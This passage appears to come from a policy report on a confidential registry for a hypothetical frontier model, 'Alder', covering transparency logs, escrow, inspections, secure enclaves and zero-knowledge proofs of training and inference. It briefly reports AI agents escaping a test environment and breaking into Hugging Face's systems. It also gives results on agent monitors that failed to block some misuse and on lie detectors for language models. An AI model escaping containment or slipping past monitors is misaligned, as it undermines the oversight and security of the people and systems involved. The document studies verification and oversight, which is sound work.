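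Persuading people to sign has been harder. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that publishers signed fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face with an older system that required them to manage their own keys. They want model-sharing sites to sign uploads by default. A registry could rely on a law requiring developers to sign, but that would not ensure that customers check the signatures.

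The checking software can fail too. A cautious reader may require proofs from several logs, so that one compromised log can't deceive them. OSV's *GO-2026-5952* (2026), a security alert still marked as unreviewed in July, describes a flaw in a Sigstore library that let a single compromised log satisfy this requirement.

### Updates, withdrawals and corrections

Nobody can edit an entry, so every change to the registry has to be a new entry that cites the old entry's number.

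| Event | What the new entry contains | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| New version of Alder | New version name and root | The content and salts behind both roots |
| Withdrawal from the market | Date and reason | Everything behind the old root |
| Error in a public field | Correct value and an explanation | Nothing extra |
| Wrong root submitted | Correct root, an explanation and the regulator's signature | The content and salts behind both roots |

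The last row needs the strictest rule, because a developer that wanted to swap Alder's weights after an accident could claim that the original root was a clerical error. The regulator should inspect the material that both roots commit to before signing.

A fault in the log's own software can be harder to repair. In 2025, a bug put incorrect data into two entries of a certificate log run by IPng. The company retired the log and started a replacement. A registry that had to replace its log could make the old log's last checkpoint the first entry of the new one, so that nobody could change the old entries without being noticed.

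The registrar may have to remove some text, such as the name of a contact person who has a legal right to deletion. The log should therefore hold only a salted hash of such text, and an ordinary database should hold the text itself. The registrar can then delete the text and the salt without changing the tree. Valsorda, whose directory also keeps the original text outside the log, warns operators to save it before logging the hash. Outsiders can't tell whether an operator has lost the text or is refusing to show it. The registrar should also log a reason for each deletion, an idea raised in IETF discussions.

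Someone also has to keep old logs available. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) scheduled Let's Encrypt's older logs to stop taking entries in November 2025 and to shut down three months later. A contributor to *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* warned that badly coordinated shutdowns could leave the people monitoring certificates without access to some that browsers still trust. Certificates expire fairly quickly, but a court may want Alder's entry in ten years, so the law should require several institutions to hold full copies.

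### What the log gives away

Even if every root is salted, anyone who reads the log can see who made an entry and when. If Alder's developer registers the model in March and launches it in June, rivals get three months' notice. They might also infer from a burst of entries that the developer is testing several candidates. Mozilla made the same point about certificates, saying that hiding the names does not change how many there are.

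Details recorded with the root can reveal more than the root itself. Alder's developer signs the number of leaves along with the root, and a competitor who saw that number, 29,803, could multiply it by the chunk size and divide by two bytes per parameter to get almost exactly one trillion parameters. The leaf count therefore belongs in the confidential filing.

Batching hides how many models a developer registers and obscures when it registered them. The developer makes one entry on the first of every month, whether or not it has anything to register. The entry is the root of a small tree with 64 places, and the developer fills the unused ones with random values that look like real commitments. When Alder launches, the developer publishes the model's own root with six extra hashes linking it to the March entry. These hashes increase the proof for one chunk of weights from 544 to 736 bytes.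 Eskandarian and colleagues proposed a similar structure to save space, in which one log entry covers a family of certificates that each last a day or a few days.

Batching weakens the evidence in two ways. If an unreleased version of Alder causes harm inside the company on 10 March, a commitment published on 1 April can't show which weights were running that day. The developer could also put two versions of Alder's filing in the same batch and later open the more convenient one, as in the reserve-root trick. To prevent both, the developer could send each root to the regulator on the day it computes it, and show the regulator what is in all 64 places before the batch goes into the log.

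The registry could instead delay publication. The regulator would receive Alder's root in March, and the registry would add it to the log at launch in June. Rivals would see nothing early, but for three months only the regulator and the developer would know the root, and they could replace it without leaving a trace in the log. Batching avoids that gap, so it is better for unreleased models. The registry should still require a readable entry on launch day, or some developers will keep released models sealed, much as Chase and United hid the names of public websites.

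## Checking the confidential filing against the commitment

The log fixes Alder's root, but that is useful only if somebody later recomputes the root from the confidential material. The regulator can do this from its own copy, ask a third party that holds one, or send inspectors to the developer. It can also have the root recomputed in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that runs code the computer's operator cannot read or alter. Because a leak of the weights would do far more harm than a leak of the documents, a registry will probably need a different arrangement for each.

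### A copy at the regulator

For documents, the regulator can simply keep the filing:

1. The developer sends the training record, evaluation report and data manifest over an encrypted connection, each with its salt and inclusion proof.
2. The regulator hashes each document with its salt, follows the proof up to the root, and compares the result with the log.
3. It stores the files and repeats the comparison before relying on them in a decision or a lawsuit.

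The regulator does the calculation itself, so it doesn't have to trust the developer that the filing matches the commitment. The public still has to trust the regulator to report a mismatch, and developers depend on the regulator's computer security, because one break-in could expose every developer's filings.

In 2016, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suffered such a break-in. Companies send it their financial reports through EDGAR, its online filing system. They can first send a test file to check that the system will accept the real one, and some put their actual unpublished earnings in the test. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker got round EDGAR's login controls, copied test files and passed them to traders. By its account, the traders dealt ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. The U.S. Attorney's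 Office for the District of New Jersey, in *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, put the number of stolen filings in the thousands. The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that it might have led to illegal trading.

Commitments would not have prevented the theft. The next comparison would have exposed any change the hacker made to a filing, but copying a file does not change its hash. The secrets stolen from EDGAR lost most of their value as soon as the companies announced their results, whereas the recipe for Alder's training data could help a competitor for years. A registry can at least tell developers to test the upload system with invented filings, and it can move real filings to a computer with no network connection after checking them.

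### A copy in escrow

An escrow agent is a third party that holds material and releases it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order or the developer's bankruptcy. For Alder's weights, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The developer brings the weights and salts to the agent, who computes the root on an offline computer and compares it with the log.
2. The agent encrypts the material and destroys the unencrypted copy.
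3. The agent splits the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The developer, the regulator and the agent take one each.
4. If a condition for release arises, the regulator and the agent rebuild the key and compute the root again.

The agent has to do the first comparison before encrypting anything. Otherwise it could unknowingly store two terabytes of random numbers for ten years.

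Both sides must trust the agent not to keep the whole key or a spare copy of the weights. A thief who took the encrypted file would also need two shares of the key to use the model. Escrow gives thieves another target, but it preserves the evidence if the developer goes bankrupt or deletes its own copy.

### Inspectors on the developer's premises

If the weights stay with the developer, inspectors have to go to them:

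1. The regulator announces a visit at short notice, and the inspectors bring an offline computer that runs the registry's published hashing program.
2. The inspectors choose which machines to read. They include some that are answering customers, because a developer could keep an untouched copy of Alder in storage while serving something else.
3. The developer connects those machines and supplies the salts.
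4. The program reads the weights and displays only the root, which the inspectors compare with the log.
5. The developer keeps the computer's storage drives when the inspectors leave.

The inspectors need their own computer because a program running on the developer's machine could display the published root without reading any weights. They still have to trust that the cable they plug in leads to the machine they chose. A careless or corrupt inspector could leak what they remembered seeing, but there would be no second copy of the weights to steal.

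Working on a company's premises can also give the company control over the investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A registry's inspectors would need a legal right to choose their own questions and machines.

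### Reading all the weights or opening a sample

Inspectors short of time could open a random sample of chunks instead of reading all 29,803. If a fraction f of the chunks differ from the registered ones, the probability that n randomly opened chunks include at least one that differs is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% differ, opening 299 chunks gives a 95% chance of finding one, and the inspectors would read about 20 gigabytes.

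But if only one chunk differs, a sample of 299 out of 29,803 has about a 1% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the inspectors would have to open more than 28,300 chunks. A single chunk holds 33.5 million parameters, so a developer could make a substantial local change to Alder that a sample of 299 would almost always miss.

A full check takes little time by comparison. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing two terabytes takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower speed, about 27 seconds for a model of roughly 15 gigabytes. At that speed Alder would take an hour, which is still practical. Inspectors who have travelled to a data centre should normally read everything.

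Sampling is more useful when there are many copies. If 500 copies of Alder were serving customers, hashing them one after another would take almost six days, while reading 299 chunks from each would take about an hour and a half. Inspectors could hash a few copies in full and sample the rest. Further training usually changes nearly every chunk, so checking even one would probably catch a retrained copy. The inspectors should draw the chunk numbers only after the developer has connected the machines, so the developer can't prepare those chunks in advance.

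### A secure enclave

An enclave can compute the root without giving the regulator the weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that a registry could adapt:

1. The enclave loads a program that both sides have inspected and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which program is running and which public key it made.
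2. The developer checks the attestation, then encrypts the weights and salts so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave computes the root and issues a second attestation containing it.
4. The regulator checks the hardware maker's signature, confirms that the program is the approved one, and compares the root with the log.

The enclave can also test the model. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an auditor sends encrypted test questions to the enclave, which returns a single overall result with hashes of the model and the test. The developer doesn't see the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them, and the auditor doesn't see the weights. An enclave can compress a model too, and attest that the smaller build came from the larger one.

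The prototype built by Chantasantitam and colleagues was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens a second from a compressed model of 8 billion parameters, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed version on a graphics processor outside an enclave produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. They expect the cost difference to fall to perhaps fivefold with graphics processors that support enclaves. Computing Alder's root doesn't require a graphics processor, because the enclave can read the weights chunk by chunk. Running Alder would take at least 22 of the 94-gigabyte graphics processors they used, and their prototype had one.

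Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, and recent attacks make that harder. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, cites researchers who tapped the connection between processor and memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and extracted the keys that sign attestations. A developer with such a key could forge an attestation for any root. Imamura therefore argues that the machine's host should be a party with no reason to forge results or steal the model. Imamura suggests cloud companies, but several of them build competing models or own shares in AI developers, so a registry would have to choose carefully.

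A broken enclave could expose both the weights and the auditor's test questions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the check on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to defeat them all. However, breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the weights or the questions. If a maker discovers a flaw and revokes the affected version, the old attestations no longer pass verification, and the developer has to repeat the check on repaired hardware, which it can do only if it still has the weights.

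### Watching a model's behaviour without its weights

To learn how a registered model behaves, the regulator could use a test environment such as KNOX, which Duddu and colleagues built. It runs AI agents inside enclaves on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor. One model plans which software tools a task requires, and another carries out the plan. A monitor checks each action and blocks any that break the plan or the rules.

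For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might send a patient's lab results to an insurer to arrange payment. If the agent tried to send them to a marketing company, a different part of US health-privacy law would apply, and the monitor might have to block the transfer. The enclave signs a record of every allowed and blocked action, together with a hash of each model's weights. A regulator receives the record and can compare the hashes with the registered ones if the enclave computes them in the registry's format.

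Duddu and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on a pool of 400 cases involving 40 simulated services, such as email and shopping. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. It did less well on privacy law, where another AI model judged each disclosure. It blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the models but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it let through 90% to 96% of the lawful ones. In a separate set of 100 cases, some tools misused the operating system in ways the monitor couldn't detect. The monitor alone prevented 74% of the violations, and the monitor combined with the operating system's own restrictions prevented all of them.

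The checks and attestations added less than 1% to the running time. That figure excludes the one-time hashing of the weights and the slowdown from running inside an enclave, which was below 7% in other benchmarks. No real regulator took part. The models' weights were already public, and the researchers excluded attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether KNOX could protect a model as valuable as Alder.

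### When a matching filing is false

Suppose Alder's developer used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in training but files a figure of 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold in California's law. The false record matches its commitment, so the regulator can catch the lie only with evidence other than what the developer wrote for the filing.

Computer logs are a good place to start. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips would need about 35 days to train Alder, but only 26 days to perform the number of operations in the false record. The developer would have to explain what the chips were doing for the other nine days. It could falsify its logs too, so inspectors should compare them with chip purchase records, cloud invoices and electricity bills, which other companies also hold.

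Inspectors can also rerun part of the training. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. If the developer commits to each checkpoint, an inspector can pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them with the recorded data and settings, and see whether the result matches the second, allowing for small rounding differences. Rerunning a thousandth of Alder's training on 1,000 chips would take about three and a half days. The inspector should also check the first checkpoint, because the developer might have started from another company's model instead of from random numbers.

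An enclave could record training as it happens, though this can't help with a model that a developer has already trained outside one. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system attests that a model came from particular data and settings without revealing either. Training data is usually too large for the enclave's memory, so the software reads it in random order from an ordinary disk, where someone could tamper with it. The system hashes each record as it arrives and combines the hashes so that the result is the same in any order. This took up 5.6% of the running time when they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and at most 2.3% when they fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

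| Fact in the filing | Evidence that could contradict it | What still rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The weights | Nothing |
| Training compute | Logs, purchases, bills, sample reruns | What each machine was working on, if the logs are incomplete |
| Data sources | Licence payments, download records, sample reruns | How the developer obtained the data, and what it used in stretches nobody reran |
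| Evaluation results | Repeating the tests on the committed weights | Whether other tests went worse |
| Security measures | Site visits, attempted break-ins | What happens between visits |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Meeting notes, staff interviews | Most of it |

Selective reporting is a problem even when every result in the filing is true. Imamura points out that a developer could run many audits inside an enclave and show only the favourable ones, each with a valid attestation. The regulator should therefore specify the tests and their settings. It could also require the developer to log each required test before running it, so that the regulator can tell if a result is missing.

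### How much the regulator needs to see

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals, compared with asking more questions or using a larger detection program. They trained detectors for three tasks, varying the level of access, the number of questions and the size of the detector.

One task resembles a risk that a regulator would face when testing Alder remotely, which is that a dishonest developer could return the model's answer to a different question. Detectors given only the final answers did no better than guessing, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and more questions did not help them. Access to the numerical score behind each answer raised detection scores by 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers raised them by roughly another 0.11.

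A second task was to detect lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. With one internal layer and 100 conversations, the detectors averaged 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers. Further layers added little. The detectors did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lies, averaging only 0.67 even with full access and the most data.

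Access mattered much less for the third task, measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Asking more questions usually reduced the error more than seeing the internals did. A regulator could therefore check Alder for bias through the ordinary customer interface, if it could ask enough questions, and demand deeper access only when it suspects deception. The effects may differ in size for Alder, because the bias and substituted-answer experiments used small classifiers with five inputs.

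### Models that nobody filed

The log can't reveal a model that its developer never registered, so an investigator has to look for it in the developer's data centres or hear about it from someone who works there.

The main technique is compute accounting, or tracking what a developer's chips were used for. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 36.5 million chip-days in a year. Training Alder took about 3.5 million, and the developer can show that serving customers took 25 million and maintenance 3 million. That leaves about 5 million chip-days unaccounted for, more than enough to train another Alder.

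*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. It describes the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | Rough cost | Can it find an undisclosed training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, through its interface, and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | No |
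| 2, moderate | Months of access to internal documents, samples of logs, compute records and staff | $1 million or more | No |
| 3, high | Several years of access to all models, training data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Major runs, if compute accounting is good enough |
| 4, very high | Continuous access, hardware checks and unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Even fairly small runs |

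In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable and expected the second to be achievable by mid-year. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if large investments began soon. A regulator that only examines what developers file would work at roughly the first two levels, so it shouldn't claim that its registry is complete.

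They also warn against auditing only a company's most visible model, because riskier versions may be in use internally or with selected customers. At the highest level, they would pay rewards to employees who report computing power that the company hasn't accounted for. They would also have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. A registry law could likewise let the regulator treat 5 million unexplained chip-days as grounds to suspect an unfiled model until the developer shows what the chips were used for.

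## Proving facts to the public while the model stays secret

Inspectors can compare Alder's weights with the published root, but the hospital can't join an inspection. It has to rely on the regulator's reports for anything beyond the public record. A zero-knowledge proof would let the hospital check some facts about Alder for itself, using published values and an ordinary computer. The developer has to produce the proof because nobody else holds the weights, and producing it takes much more computation than running the model.

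### What a proof adds to a commitment

Suppose the developer wants to show that Alder answers at least 900 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Luck and colleagues divide such a proof into a public statement and a hidden witness, with a fixed check that connects them.

| Part of the proof | For this claim |
|---|---|
| Public statement | Alder's root, the 1,000 questions with their correct answers, and the pass mark of 900 |
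| Hidden witness | The weights and the salts |
| Check | Hash the weights and salts and compare the result with the root; run the model on every question; count the correct answers |

Anyone with the weights could run this check directly. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs it and proves that it did so correctly. Readers learn that Alder passed, but not whether it got 900 questions right or 990, or which ones it missed. The check must compare the weights with the root as well as score the answers, because otherwise the developer could run the test on a better model.

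Balan and colleagues list the properties that a proof system needs. An honest developer can prove any true claim (completeness), a dishonest one can't prove a false claim (soundness), and the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true (zero knowledge). A registry also needs proof that the developer has suitable weights, because proof that such weights exist would show nothing about the developer's model. There are far more possible two-terabyte files than 256-bit roots, so countless files share Alder's root, although nobody could find a second one. Some of those files are probably models that would answer all 1,000 questions correctly.

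To make a proof, the developer's software writes down every intermediate number in the calculation, along with equations that the numbers must satisfy. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use this equation for dividing a by c and rounding to the nearest whole number b:

2a + c = 2cb + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

For 7 ÷ 2, which rounds up to 4, both sides equal 16 when r is 0. If the developer had written 3, r would have to be 4, which is out of range.

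The software then combines the equations into one claim that two polynomials are equal, and the checker tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the point comes from a set of 2¹²⁴ values, a false calculation passes with a probability of about 5 in 10³². The checker therefore needs only a few numbers instead of the whole calculation. The developer mixes random values into the calculation beforehand so that those numbers reveal nothing secret.

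A published proof has to convince people who never interact with the developer, so the software computes the random point by hashing everything the developer has committed to so far. Any reader can recompute the point, and the developer can't simply pick a convenient one.

### ZKAudit: from training data to audit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAudit, the first system to prove both how a modern neural network was trained and the results of later audits. It works as follows:

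1. The developer commits to every item of training data and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses the items, so the developer can't choose an order that steers the result.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model, and proves each batch of updates.
4. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
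5. Someone who wants an audit sends a program to run on the data or the weights. The developer publishes the program's output and a proof that it ran the program on the committed material.

The third step shows that the committed data and the public starting point produced the weights, which a committed data list alone can't show.

The models were very small. One was MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters in its standard size, and the other was a film recommender. Proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. When the classifier was adapted to photographs of skin diseases, flowers and cars, its accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training. A developer willing to lose up to one percentage point of accuracy could prove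 a whole training run for as little as $282.

The audits varied widely in price. Proving how similar each of 1,020 flower photographs was to a copyright holder's picture, according to a numerical measure, cost $108. Checking whether the recommender had pushed a film down its rankings cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. The most expensive audit examined how the recommendations would have changed with different inputs or training settings. It cost $8,456 because it required proofs of two training runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million cost of an average financial audit of an S&P 500 company. The comparison favors their method, since a financial audit covers a whole company and theirs covered one small recommender.

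ZKAudit hides the weights but reveals the architecture, which would be a serious leak for Alder. A competitor who knew the number of layers and their dimensions could calculate the parameter count, which the registry keeps in the confidential filing. This problem is only partly solved. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is meant to hide a model's depth, width and general type, but the current version makes the coarse dimensions public and leaves for later work the task of hiding which of several architectures a model uses.

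Publishing a commitment for every item also reveals how many items there are. ZKAudit does not protect against poisoned data. If someone plants harmful examples in the training set, the developer can still prove that it trained on that set as promised.

Researchers have since begun to extend proofs of training to language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that, for the operations it covers, proving a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds on its smallest model (0.125 billion parameters) and 130.6 seconds on its largest (13 billion). At the largest model's rate, proving all of Alder's 20 trillion training tokens would take about 160,000 years on the same equipment, and Alder is 77 times larger than that model. A proof of frontier training could therefore cover only a small sample of the run. For now, inspectors can check much the same thing by rerunning parts of the training, but the public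 has to trust the inspectors.

### Did this answer come from Alder?

Proving one answer is much easier than proving a training run, and it addresses the hospital's original question. The procedure would be:

1. The developer publishes a second commitment to the weights, in the form that the proof system uses. An inspector confirms that it covers the same numbers as the registered root.
2. The hospital sends its question and receives an answer as usual.
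3. The developer proves that the committed model produces this answer to this question.
4. The hospital's software checks the proof against the second commitment.

The hospital doesn't need to know who handled its question along the way. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service might secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might tamper with the text. If the hospital bought access to Alder through a reseller, the proof would expose a switch by either the reseller or the developer.

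Anthropic published that work on 2 November 2026 with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Their system, FlashProve, can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. As of December 2026, Maverick appears to be the largest language model with a reported full proof and proving time. A possible exception is the DeepSeek model behind ZK-DeepSeek, the provable version presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), since DeepSeek has released models both smaller and larger than Maverick.

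Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor, or one 1,024-token request about every nine seconds. The processor works on 24 requests at a time, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. Each proof is about 18.8 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. Proving took about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as serving the same model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

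Before the first proof, the developer spends 39 minutes committing to the weights. The commitment can hide the weights for only a limited number of batches. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests. One graphics processor would need almost five years to produce that many proofs, but a large service could reach the limit much sooner and would then have to commit again.

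If Alder used all of its trillion parameters for every token, each token would take about 62 times as much computation as one of Maverick's. If proving time grew in proportion, a 1,024-token request would take about nine and a half minutes to prove on one processor with enough memory. The hospital could spend that long proving a disputed answer that affects a patient's treatment, but probably not every answer its staff receive.

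The hospital also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve uses Lean, a language for writing machine-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. It also includes a slow reference checker written in Lean, which agreed with the faster everyday checker on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. A registry that accepted such proofs would need someone to compare the three.

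### What the proof leaves out

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the model ranks highest to come next. This suits a multiple-choice question, where the answer is one letter, much better than a page of medical advice. Solberg describes an optional setting that checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. It also can't detect when a provider has cut a reply short, because the shortened reply passes as a complete one.

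Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. On one graphics processor, Sable proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and cost 6.4 cents. Solberg also proved a 16,384-token sequence in 398 seconds. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

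However, Sable doesn't mask the values that its proofs reveal. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public. Alder's developer couldn't safely offer Sable proofs to the hospital's staff every day.

Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, not of the version that companies normally serve. Even small differences can lead the two versions to choose different words. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions' top-ranked tokens matched at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, a 100-token reply would almost certainly contain a mismatch, and an honest developer that served the ordinary version couldn't prove its own answer. Song adds that such a failure also leaks information, because whether it occurs depends on the hidden calculation.

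The developer could serve the whole-number version as a separate build to customers who want proofs, though it might be slightly less capable. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The hospital might accept that loss, but it should know that most customers use a different build.

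### Proving a sample of the work

A developer can do less work by proving only part of each calculation. Language models process text in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that hashes the results between layers and proves each layer separately, so that many machines can share the work. Its tests went only up to the dimensions of GPT-2. Because each layer can be proved separately, the checker can ask for proofs of just a few layers, chosen at random.

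*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested this on Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The software divided the model into 163 chunks, committed to the results passed between them, and proved five chunks, three of them picked at random. Committing and proving took 1,259 seconds, and checking took 46 seconds. But the test allowed at most eight tokens of text, and running the model in whole-number form took 97.4% of the total time, or more than 13 hours. If the developer falsified a single chunk, three random samples would have about a 2% chance of finding it. The chance of detection would be far higher if the developer had replaced the entire model.

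Song's system uses sampling to avoid the mismatch between versions. The developer serves its normal model while the software records intermediate results. Afterwards, the developer proves that a random sample of the steps is correct, to within the rounding error its hardware could produce. By default, the system is designed to catch a developer if at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, is wrong. Each sample then has at least an even chance of finding a fault, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song uses that many because a dishonest developer could retry until the samples missed every fault, and the calculation allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts.

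Under those thresholds, a provider could falsify just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to one tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. In a less demanding setting, with random numbers from an outside source, proving an answer from a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. The design aims to verify the model that customers really use, which is what a registry needs, but it is far from able to handle Alder.

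Anchuri and colleagues reduce the cost much further by replacing the proof with a statistical check. The developer commits to the output of every neuron, the basic unit of a neural network. The checker picks a neuron in the final layer and recalculates its output from the neurons that feed into it, using

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here a_j is the neuron's output, each a_i is an input, w_ij is the weight on that input, and φ is a fixed function. The checker then picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the calculation for it, working back layer by layer to the original question. Checking isolated neurons would work less well, because the researchers found that differences between models usually appear only in the later layers.

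The developer's part takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof, but the developer has to send somewhat more data. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method reliably detected models that behaved very differently from the promised one. Several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed, but the method doesn't guarantee that a cleverer forgery would fail. The checker also sees real weights at every step, so the method is better suited to a regulator than to the public.

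### Auditing a few requests at random

The developer can also run the model normally and produce proofs for only a few complete answers. In IMMACULATE, by Guo and colleagues, an auditor sends questions that look like any other customer's. The auditor waits for the answers before asking the developer to prove how closely its calculation followed the committed model. The developer must already have committed to the scores behind each answer, so it can't invent better ones afterwards.

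The scheme added about 1% to the cost of running the service, because the developer makes few proofs. If a developer cheats on a fraction α of requests, and auditing a cheated request exposes it with probability d, the chance that N audits all miss the cheating is (1 − αd)ᴺ. If α is 10% and d is 1%, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the developer, however many requests the service handles.

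Guo and colleagues assume that the auditor is honest, that the developer can't recognise the auditor's questions, and that the developer cheats on at least 10% of requests to save money. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that quietly switches to a cheaper model at busy times, but not for an insider who tampers with the answers to a single customer. If an insider tampered with only one answer in 1,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 audits for the same 95% chance.

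The registry's rules could fill part of that gap by letting customers demand proofs for a random selection of their own past requests. If the developer cheated on every request from the hospital, and each audit had only a 1% chance of catching it, about 300 audits would give a 95% chance of discovery. A secure enclave would cost less than any of these proofs, but customers would have to trust the hardware's maker.

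| Work and method | Model | Measured cost | Weights hidden? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: full proof (FlashProve) | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times normal serving, per processor | Yes | Checks one token by default, on a whole-number version |
| Solberg: full proof | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Whole-number version |
| *Seal, Then Sample*: 5 of 163 chunks | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds, plus many hours to run the model | No | Rarely catches a single false chunk |
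| Song: sampled steps | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds of processor time | Yes by design, but part of the security proof is unfinished | Tolerates errors in almost half the work |
| Anchuri and colleagues: statistical check | 7 billion | Milliseconds | No | No guarantee against a skilful forger |
| Guo and colleagues: random audits | Several types of language model | About 1% extra for the service | Yes | Misses rare or targeted cheating |

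### Commit first, then choose the questions

A valid proof of a good score on a test set that the developer already knew need not predict how the model will behave in use. Luck and colleagues therefore require test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. A registry could apply their remedy in this order:

1. The developer commits to the weights and the training data, and the log's witnesses sign a checkpoint that includes the commitment.
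2. Only then does the auditor draw fresh questions at random from the kind of cases the claim covers.
3. The developer receives the questions and proves the committed model's score.
4. The auditor never uses those questions again. The next model, or the next version of this one, gets a new set.

After the first step, the developer can no longer adjust Alder to suit the auditor's questions. The auditor shouldn't take the questions from a public benchmark, because the developer may have trained Alder on it or picked the version that scored best on it. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it relies on known public test data or reuses questions that the developer has largely seen.

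The public will want evidence that the auditor didn't choose easy questions to help the developer. The auditor could write a large bank of questions, commit to it, and then use random numbers published after the signed checkpoint to select which ones to use. Preparing a new bank for every model would be expensive, especially if doctors or biologists had to write it, so the registry should budget for it.

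Publishing the test also spoils it for future models. Readers need the questions to check the claim that Alder got 900 of 1,000 right, but the developers of every future model can read them too. Publishing questions about dangerous pathogens might itself be harmful. The auditor could instead publish a commitment to the questions, and the developer could prove the model's score on them without revealing them. The public could then verify the score but would have to trust the auditor that the questions were fair.

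The number of questions depends on how precise the claim has to be. For an error of at most ε, with a probability of δ that the true figure is worse, a standard formula gives

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ at 5%, the auditor needs 600 questions for an error of 5 percentage points and 14,979 for an error of 1 point. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used the same sample sizes for the film recommender. If Alder got 95% of 600 fresh questions right, the auditor could be 95% confident that its accuracy on similar questions was at least 90%. The formula works only if the auditor draws the questions independently of the model, so it would not apply to a test that the developer knew in advance.

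At the speed estimated earlier for Alder, one graphics processor would need about four days to prove the answers to 600 multiple-choice questions of about 1,024 tokens each. The larger test would take more than three months, though many processors could share the work. The developer could publish each answer with its proof and let readers count the correct ones. Hiding the individual answers would require another proof.

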